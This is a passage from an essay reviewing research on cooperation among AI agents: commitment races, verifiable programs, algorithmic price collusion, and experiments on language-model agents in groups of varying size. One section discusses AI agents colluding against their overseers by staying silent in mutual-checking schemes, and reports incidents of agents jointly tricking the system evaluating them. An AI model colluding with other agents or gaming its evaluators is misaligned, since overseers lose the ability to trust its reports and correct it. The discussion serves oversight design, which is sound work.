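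An agent that expects others to predict it and adapt can therefore gain by committing early to a demand. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses the danger this creates for agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Such agents don't care, for example, whether someone's earlier bad behaviour led to the choice they face.

Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units. Each names the amount it wants, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 10. If B's program predicts A's demand and asks for whatever remains, A can demand 9 and get it. B's owner may foresee this and submit a program that demands 9 without looking at A's program. If A's owner does the same, both get nothing. The timing of the demands matters less here than which agent predicts the other's. An agent that commits before studying the other can't be pressured, but it doesn't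 know whether their demands are compatible.

This danger grows with group size. Suppose a joint project can survive one greedy demand but not two, and each member has a 10% chance of committing to a greedy demand. The project fails 1% of the time with two members, 26% of the time with ten, and more than 99.9% of the time with a hundred.

An agent gains nothing from a greedy commitment if its target doesn't simply adapt to it. B could accept a demand for 9 with a probability just below 5/9, so that A would get slightly less than 5 on average and would do better to ask for 5, which B always accepts. If A demands 9 anyway, B gets about 0.56 on average instead of the 1 it would get by giving in, so B benefits from this policy only if it deters such demands. For that, A must be able to predict B's response before committing, so in this case being easy to model protects B.

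This policy also limits the damage from honest disagreement about what is fair. If A thinks it deserves 6 and B thinks A deserves 5, B accepts A's demand almost five times out of six. An agent that refused every demand it considered unfair would never reach agreement with A.

Another possible defence is for an agent not to simulate the other until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can resist this kind of influence that way, but in April 2025 its author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed method can stop a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster. An agent that refuses to simulate the other also gives up the benefits of modelling, since it can't make its cooperation depend on what the other will do.

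In larger groups, other members can protect the target of a threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives an example with three agents, in which the first threatens the second to get the outcome that the third likes least. The third agent can make the threat ineffective by committing to a response before the others commit, but the threat works if the first agent commits before the third.

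A group can also restrict the kinds of commitment its members make. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. Multilateral commitments are much harder to use for extortion, since nobody would consent to a threat against themselves. The group could also let members withdraw any commitment during a waiting period, so that they can resolve clashes before they are bound. Members might then compete to be the last to back down, but they would at least know about the clash.

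Banning all unilateral commitments would remove a useful defence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) points out that an agent can use a commitment to protect itself from threats, much as a government might adopt a policy of never negotiating with terrorists.

### Hiding, and showing code that doesn't run

Threats and promises work only if others believe the agent will carry them out, which gives an agent a reason to fake them. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) includes "fake committers", who accept an agreement and then do the opposite. In that model, an agent that breaks an agreement has to compensate a partner who kept it. In the ditch example, a farmer who breaks a promise to dig gains 0.25, so any compensation above that would make cheating unprofitable if somebody could collect it.

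If nobody can, the others have to verify the agent's program beforehand. Reading the code tells them nothing useful if the agent can swap in a lookalike undetected, so they also need to know that the program they read is the one that will act, and that nobody can change or override it in the meantime. It must also be complete, because a hidden memory or an extra instruction could change what it does.

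Verification is easier if agents want others to understand them. Critch and colleagues argue that programs such as DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that the other agent will cooperate, give others a reason to cooperate and to make their code easy to read. DupocBot defects against any agent that hides its code.

How well this works depends on how many agents behave like DupocBot. Suppose a share p of the farmers dig when they can't tell what a neighbour will do, and the rest, like DupocBot, stay at home. A farmer whose program is readable and cooperative gets 0.5 from each pairing. One who hides a program that never digs gets 0.75p on average, which is more than 0.5 only if p is above two thirds. Large groups can avoid false alarms by giving members the benefit of the doubt, as the section before last showed, but if they are too generous they also make hiding profitable.

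Economists have found a similar pressure to reveal information. In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton recount a classic result that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove what they know will act as if they had all disclosed everything. For example, if the sellers of the best goods prove their quality, buyers will expect less of the remaining sellers. The best of those then have a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst seller stays silent. This can fail if proof is expensive, or if buyers think that a silent seller may have no way to prove anything.

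*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies situations in which one party would use full knowledge of a person to offer her terms she only just accepts. In some equilibria, she may do worse if she can show evidence about herself than if she had none to show.

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate a similar problem with two countries on the brink of war over territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of it without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Suppose, for illustration, that country 2 would win a war 20% of the time if it is weak and 80% of the time if it is strong, and that fighting costs each side 10% of the territory's value. A weak country 2 would then accept 10% of the territory, but a strong one would accept only 70% or more.

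If country 1 thinks there is a 25% chance that country 2 is strong, it does better to offer 0.1 of the territory than 0.7. It gets 0.7 on average from the lower offer and 0.3 from the higher one. But a strong country 2 responds to the lower offer by going to war, from which it expects a net gain of 0.7 and country 1 expects 0.1. Each would have been better off by 0.1 if they had divided the territory, with 0.8 for country 2 and 0.2 for country 1.

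Country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places in its defences is weak. Country 1 wouldn't risk a surprise attack without knowing where the weak point was, but after an inspection it could attack safely. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead even though country 2 could have proved its strength.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 would submit a program that reveals its private information only to a program that will respond as agreed, in this case by dividing the territory 0.8 to 0.2 and not attacking. If country 1 submits any other program, country 2's program punishes country 1 and withholds the information, which might have let country 1 avoid the punishment.

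DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this set-up with any number of players. Any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could expect, given what it privately knows, when the others punish it. They also construct programs that use grounded simulation to reach such outcomes in equilibrium. A player who deviates gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, where ε sets how often the programs skip the simulation. This limit is about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01 and 11% when it is 0.05.

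In practice, anyone who reads a program's code may find the secret before the program has decided whether to reveal it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, so that an agent can show how it decides without showing what it knows. This would also solve the problem with the password. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only their chosen actions and any information the agents agreed to share. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside.

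Both ideas are far from practical use. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are not transparent enough, and that separately trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents, and that their ways of making commitments may be incompatible.

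### Cooperation at other people's expense

If agents manage to verify one another and cooperate, people outside the group may suffer. Suppose two petrol stations serve 1,000 drivers a day, each of whom fills one tank at the cheaper station. Each station can price its petrol to make a profit of either 10 or 6 per tank, and if their prices match, they split the drivers equally. The table shows their daily profits, with station A's first.

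| | B takes 10 | B takes 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A takes 10 | 5,000, 5,000 | 0, 6,000 |
| A takes 6 | 6,000, 0 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the drivers benefit when the stations fail to cooperate. If the owners used programs like DupocBot, both stations would take 10 per tank and the drivers would pay 4,000 more a day. The owners wouldn't need to meet or message each other. The logic is the same as for the farmers' ditch, except that here the drivers pay for the owners' gains.

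Drivers are normally better protected from high prices when there are more stations. With ten, each earns 1,000 a day if they all keep prices high and 600 if they all charge the lower price, but a station that undercuts the others alone earns 6,000. Suppose the stations can only watch each other's prices, and all switch to the lower price for good once one of them undercuts. Two stations can then keep prices high if the chance of another round is at least one third, but ten stations need a chance of at least about 93%. The difficulty of cooperating in large groups therefore protects customers, and programs that read one another before setting prices could remove that protection.

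Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as generally meaning secretive cooperation at the expense of others. They warn that AI systems may learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers never intended it, and that existing laws may not cover this. They cite a growing body of theoretical and experimental work on pricing algorithms, and a real case from Germany, where many petrol stations began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. These algorithms set prices using past prices, information about competitors and the weather. In markets with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. The algorithms used market data rather than each other's code, so two sellers may be able to collude with much weaker information than programs have in a program game. We can't infer from this figure whether larger groups could do the same.

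AI agents could also collude against the people who oversee them. Some approaches to AI safety have agents check one another's work or argue against each other in front of a human judge, and these may fail if the agents cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent is tempted to report the other, but both prefer that neither does, so cooperating means staying silent.

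Increasing the reward for reporting should work if the agents can't predict each other. But if they can read each other's programs completely, it may change nothing, because an agent that switches to reporting will find that the other reports it too. It never gets the reward for being the only one to report. The overseers can still make silence less rewarding for both agents, or limit what the agents learn about each other.

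Duclaux and colleagues argue that designers should choose how much agents can learn about one another. In their experiments, cooperation generally increased with transparency, which suggests that agents would find it harder to collude if they knew less about each other.

Agents that run on the same model may also know that they are alike, and this is hard to hide from them. Hammond and colleagues note that this knowledge could lead them to cooperate through superrational reasoning. Overseers could reduce the risk of collusion by using agents from different developers to check each other.

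Incentives may not explain everything that agents do together, either. Duclaux and colleagues mention 2026 reports of incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to these reports, the agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This looks irrational for the individual agents, so removing the rewards for collusion might not prevent it alone.

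Limiting what agents know about each other also prevents useful cooperation, since the farmers need the same information to keep their ditch clear. An alternative is to let people see what the agents can see. An official who can read both stations' programs can tell that each one keeps its price high because the other does, which makes it much harder to collude in secret. If agents cooperate only after checking a proof, people can check the same proof. Such oversight would conflict with DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box, which hides the exchange from everyone outside, unless the overseers could also inspect the programs that go into it.

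Human oversight of this kind has limits. People can understand a short pricing program but not the weights of a large neural network. If they rely on other AI agents to interpret the network, those agents might collude too. The overseers also need the power to act on what they find. If they publish the programs, they may help the sellers predict one another. A regulator could avoid this by collecting the programs and keeping them confidential.

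## Language-model agents in groups of different sizes

Most of the experiments described so far put agents in pairs, and the figures for larger groups came from calculations. Researchers have also run groups of dozens or hundreds of language-model agents. In some, the agents only have to agree with one another, and recent models seem to manage this even in large groups. In others, each agent gains by free-riding, and the main study of such groups found that cooperation collapsed as the groups grew.

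### Agreeing on an arbitrary opinion

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions at random. They picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asked it to choose again. After an average of ten turns per agent, they checked whether the group agreed. If it didn't, they split it by opinion and let each part start again. A group of 150 agents running Meta's model Llama 3 70B kept splitting until the parts were small enough to agree.

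Let m be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If β is 0, agents ignore the others and choose at random. In a group split 60 to 40, an agent sides with the majority 60% of the time if β is 1 and 77% of the time if β is 3.

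No lasting majority forms if β is below 1. If β is above 1, most agents settle on the same opinion, but all N agents agree only if β exceeds roughly (log N)/2, where log is the natural logarithm. This is because each agent in a group that already agrees switches away with a probability of about e^(−2β). When β is (log N)/2, that probability is 1/N, so about one agent dissents at any time. A group of 1,000 can therefore reach full agreement only if each member switches away less than about once in a thousand turns.

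For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. The group size at which the two meet is the model's critical group size. It was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold in groups of 1,000, the largest that De Marzo and colleagues tried. Critical group size grew exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

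De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number and conclude that the best models coordinate on a larger scale than informal human groups. But Dunbar was counting personal relationships, and these agents have none, since they remember nothing between turns and see everybody's opinion in a list. The sizes also depend on requiring full agreement. If β stayed at 2, about 98% of a very large group would agree. A group of 1,000 with 20 dissenters does not meet the requirement but may be coordinated well enough for most purposes.

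In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the critical size reflects how well a model can read a count off a list. De Marzo and colleagues report no major differences between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, which is evidence against this explanation. Itkin's own critical sizes aren't comparable with theirs, because he sets the threshold at β = 1 for every group size.

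This experiment provides little evidence about cheap modelling, whatever explains the limit. No agent gains by holding the minority opinion, so none is tempted to hold it. The agents also don't have to predict anything, because the list shows everyone's current opinion. They only need to follow the majority, which is different from conditional cooperation. If most members of a group started by free-riding, perfect majority-followers would all end up free-riding.

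### Later models

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, the majority force β stayed the same or rose slightly between groups of 20 and groups of 500. The threshold for full agreement still rises over that range, from 1.5 to 3.1, but if β no longer falls as groups grow, much larger groups can stay above the threshold. The critical sizes of the older models may therefore partly reflect a weakness that newer models don't have.

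Agents that follow one another reliably are also easier to steer. Models often prefer one of two real opinions, so the 2026 paper adds a bias h to the formula:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

If β is large and h is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members would not have chosen. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" consistently moved towards the first, but when 90% of the agents started with the second, virtually all the groups stayed with it. Temporary pressure can have the same effect. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, the group adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed. But on renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

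In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied coordination without a list of opinions. Two agents meet at random, and each names one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent meetings.

Nearly every group settled on a single word, whatever its size. The main exceptions were large groups running Llama 3.1, which failed to agree for two of the eleven word pairs. The winning word was easier to predict in larger groups, because an early run of luck can decide the outcome in a small group but averages out in a large one. Above a certain size, every group that agreed chose the same word. That size was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another.

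Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one their agents favoured at the start. Single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one agent or a few may therefore give a poor prediction of what a large group will do.

Flint and colleagues could study such large groups because they found a way to model the agents with little computation. They measured how likely each model was to say each word after every possible sequence of remembered meetings, and stored the probabilities in a table. Simulations based on the table closely matched the behaviour of the real models. An agent with access to the same model could also predict its partners this way, but only in a game with few enough possible histories to list in a table.

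Communication between agents doesn't always produce larger groups. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) had agents with competing incentives choose between red and blue, and measured the largest connected group of the same colour. For most of the openly available models, this group was larger on average without communication than with local communication. With communication, it was usually no larger than if the agents had moved at random.

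### Groups of four and groups of sixty-four

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied group size in three 20-round games where players gain by free-riding.

- In the public goods game, r is 2.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes 1 each, and nothing otherwise.
- In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock that regrows. Each can take a modest amount or twice as much, and if everyone takes twice as much, the stock is gone for good after one round.

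Willis and colleagues asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. They asked for a collective attitude in half of the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and a selfish one in the other half. The models produced 9,216 programs. During a game, each program receives the number of players who cooperated in earlier rounds but not their identities.

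Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. The assistants play in random groups of either 4 or 64, and users tend to copy others whose assistants earned more. The table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
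|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Cooperation nearly disappeared in the large groups. Even the 23% in the collective-risk game is no better than the 24% that 64 players would get if nobody ever contributed.

Two familiar causes may explain most of this seemingly strong effect of group size on cooperation, and neither has to do with how hard it is to predict others. The first is that a larger group gives each member more reason to free-ride. In the public goods game, a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of 4 and 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, if the other players each contribute half the time, a player has a 38% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of 4 and a 10% chance in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, a player who takes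 twice as much keeps all of the extra harvest but shares the damage to the stock with everyone else.

The second cause is the way groups form. If 40% of users choose the collective attitude, about one random group of four in 39 consists entirely of their assistants. These groups do very well, and other users copy their attitude. A random group of 64 almost never consists entirely of such assistants. Rare reciprocators in Boyd and Richerson's model were similarly unlikely to be grouped together.

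Willis and colleagues also ran groups with fixed shares of collective and selfish programs, in sizes from 4 to 256. In the common-pool game, groups made up only of collective programs written by Claude or GPT did well at every size, so these programs can sustain cooperation in large groups when there are no selfish programs to exploit it. Gemini's collective programs did well in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 they reached only 50% of the possible welfare, even without selfish programs.

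In the public goods game, many of the collective programs were conditional cooperators. In tests with groups of four, Claude's and GPT's typically resembled a rule that cooperates if at least one of the other three players cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's were closer to a rule that requires all three to have cooperated. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups fell sharply once the share of collective programs dropped to about 40%.

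These were small, inexpensive models working with little reasoning effort. The results depended on how strongly users favoured higher payoffs, but large groups did worse throughout. Every player is a program that a developer could read before using it, as Willis and colleagues recommend. The other players never see its code, so the experiment shows what happens when agents can't easily model each other.

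### More agents without larger groups

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) kept the group size at six and varied the size of the population that the members came from.

The game is another collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, so the group as a whole gains on average from paying only if p is above a half.

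Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models. They used the average payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied those who earned more. Within a group, whoever pays less ends up with more than the others. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the last. At a risk of 90%, groups drawn from the population that copying produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random.

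With 30 agents that met at random tables of six, copying instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. Gemini almost always paid exactly 2 a round. A model that ruins its own table no longer looks successful when agents can also compare themselves with agents at other tables. The change occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. Willis and colleagues kept the number of users fixed and made the groups larger, which had the opposite effect. The games differ, but both results suggest that a large number of agents can cooperate more easily in small groups than when they all share one public good.

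The same study gives reason to doubt that agents would make good use of better predictions. Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk level above zero, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Four of the five also paid at zero risk, when paying could only lose them money. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk but still paid about 20 units at 10% risk.

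Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether paying or keeping the money would bring the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, but their payments in the game hardly changed. A strong dislike of risk could explain part of this mismatch, but not why they paid when the risk was zero.

In 1,000 of the games, one model played with five scripted partners. Most models responded to their partners, but rarely in the way that would have earned them the most. The models made the best series of payments in 186 games, and in all of these that series was the equal share they tended to pay anyway. They had to learn about their partners during the game, which excuses some early mistakes, but Qwen and Grok 4.20 kept paying large amounts after the outcome was settled. Conditional cooperation requires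 an agent to predict what the others will do and adjust its own action accordingly, and these models were often weak at adjusting.

A group that pays exactly the target amount also has no margin for an unreliable member. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen took one of the six places, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, usually because of the missing payment in the last round. Groups of Claude agents paid slightly more than they had to, so they could still reach the target without that payment.

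### Does stronger reasoning help?

A model that reasons better should be better at predicting others, but it may also be quicker to work out that free-riding earns more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Before each round, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not.

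The table gives the average contribution and the share of decisions in which an agent gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

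People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed 18.3 on average. The explanations o1-mini generated included the point that giving nothing maximised its own payoff. But reasoning didn't always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini at medium effort never free-rode and nearly always gave a middling amount. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and all these models are now old.

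Newer models defect even without reasoning at length. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the three-player public goods game with r = 1.5. In games played once, all the recent models defected nearly every time, and only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The instructions probably contributed to the defection, because Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

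Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player.

- Repetition: the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- Reputation: players change partners every round and see what the new partner did before. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediator: players can let a mediator, whose plan they know in advance, act for them.
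- Contract: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. In the next table, 0% means everyone gets the payoff from universal defection, and 100% means everyone gets the payoff from universal cooperation. The last column shows the result after higher-earning models have become more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
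|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation with fuller history | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

The models gave much the same reasons for cooperating under these arrangements as for defecting without them, mostly that it maximised their own payoff. Better reasoning therefore seems to help when cooperating gives a model the higher payoff and to hurt when it doesn't. With a mediator, GPT-4o scored 24%, while recent models from Anthropic and Google scored about 86%. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference in itself, since Gemini 3 Flash scored 87% with it and 85% without.

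In the two most successful arrangements, agents can read beforehand what will happen if they cooperate, whereas in the others they have to infer it from past behaviour. This fits the view that readable commitments make cooperation easier, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because a contract also changes the payoffs and a mediator decides for the players. Giving agents a fuller history didn't increase cooperation; they cooperated slightly less, though the difference is within the margin of error.

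None of these games had more than three players, so they don't show how the arrangements would work in large groups. A mediator ought to do well there, because each member has only one plan to understand, however many others take part. Repetition may do worse. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game even when they knew they would probably meet the same players again.

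### The experiment that would fill the gap

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined a common effort. This shows that large numbers of agents can act together, but it does not show that they did so because they could model one another. The agents could exchange messages, and there was no comparison with a smaller group or with agents that knew less about each other. It is also unclear whether any of them would have gained by staying out.

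Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on groups of people and of AI agents in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*. In their summary of the evidence on language models, larger groups bring diminishing returns and are harder to coordinate. That doesn't settle whether easier modelling of other agents would help, because none of the experiments described here varies both group size and the agents' access to one another's code or strategies.

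Several studies have varied either the size of the group or what agents can learn about each other, but not both. Willis and colleagues changed the size of the group but told programs only how many players had cooperated. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let agents read each other's programs, but only in pairs. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) compared anonymous with public behaviour in a public goods game that always had ten players. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), changed the return on contributions, the language and the model, but always used three players.

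A direct test could build on Willis and colleagues' method, since their agents already write programs. Each program would choose once whether to contribute, so that agents couldn't rely on reciprocity instead of prediction.

1. The group would have 4, 16 or 64 members.
2. Programs would receive no information about the others, the full code of the others, or a verdict on each member from a single inspector. A further set of groups would receive code from programs in a different group, to check that longer inputs alone don't change behaviour.
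3. In one version r would stay at 2. In the other it would rise in proportion to the group, so that the personal loss from contributing stays the same.
4. Reading another member's code would be free or would reduce the reader's payoff by a set amount.

The third point matters most for interpreting the results. Without it, nobody could tell whether a large group failed because its members couldn't predict one another or because each had more to gain by free-riding.

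The test should also allow for mistakes in reading, which add up in large groups. A program that judges each of the others correctly 88% of the time, about as well as the best model in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, has roughly a one in 3,000 chance of judging all 63 correctly. Researchers would need to include programs that tolerate a few apparent free-riders, and to count cooperators mistaken for free-riders separately from undetected free-riders.

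The claim would be supported if the gap in cooperation between groups of 4 and groups of 64 were smaller when programs could read one another. If reading code raised cooperation equally at every size, it would help agents cooperate without making larger cooperating groups possible. If the large groups cooperated more only when they received the inspector's verdicts, sharing information would matter more than each member's own ability to model the rest.
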